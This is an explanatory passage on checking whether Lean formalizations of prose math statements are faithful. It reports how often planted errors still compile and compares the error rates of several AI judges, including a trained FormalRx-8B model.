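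For everyday work, people would like a model to translate the statements too. In *FormalRx*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) show that compiling in Lean is weak evidence that a translation is faithful. They took 17,825 pairs of a prose statement and a faithful Lean translation, and had Claude Sonnet 4 plant 28 kinds of error in the translations, such as a missing assumption, a sum over the wrong range or a subtraction that stops at zero. Of about 70,000 altered statements, some 56,700 still compiled.

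Language models can compare the two versions, but this reintroduces a fallible check. Wang and colleagues tested several models on ConsistencyCheck, a collection of translations in which experts had marked naturally occurring errors. About a third of the translations were wrong. The published scores imply roughly the following error rates.

| Judge | Wrong translations accepted | Faithful translations rejected |
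|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 2% |
| FormalRx-8B | 35% | 27% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32% | 8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13% | 36% |

If a third of the translations are wrong, about 79% of the ones Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts are faithful, compared with 91% for GPT-5.2. A strict judge suits this task because wrongly rejecting a translation requires another attempt, while wrongly accepting one can lead to a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

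FormalRx-8B, the small model that Wang and colleagues trained, gives a verdict, names the type of error, points to the faulty code and writes a corrected statement. On 7,030 test pairs, mostly with planted errors, it gave the right location for 75% and the right correction for 73%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, without special training, was nearly as good, at 74% and 71%.

If a rejection doesn't identify the fault, the translator has to search for it. In Stechly and colleagues' planning experiment, GPT-4 solved more Blocksworld problems when the checker named the first error. But a model that follows a wrong diagnosis may change a correct part of the statement. The new version needs to be compared with the prose again, since it will probably compile whether or not it matches.
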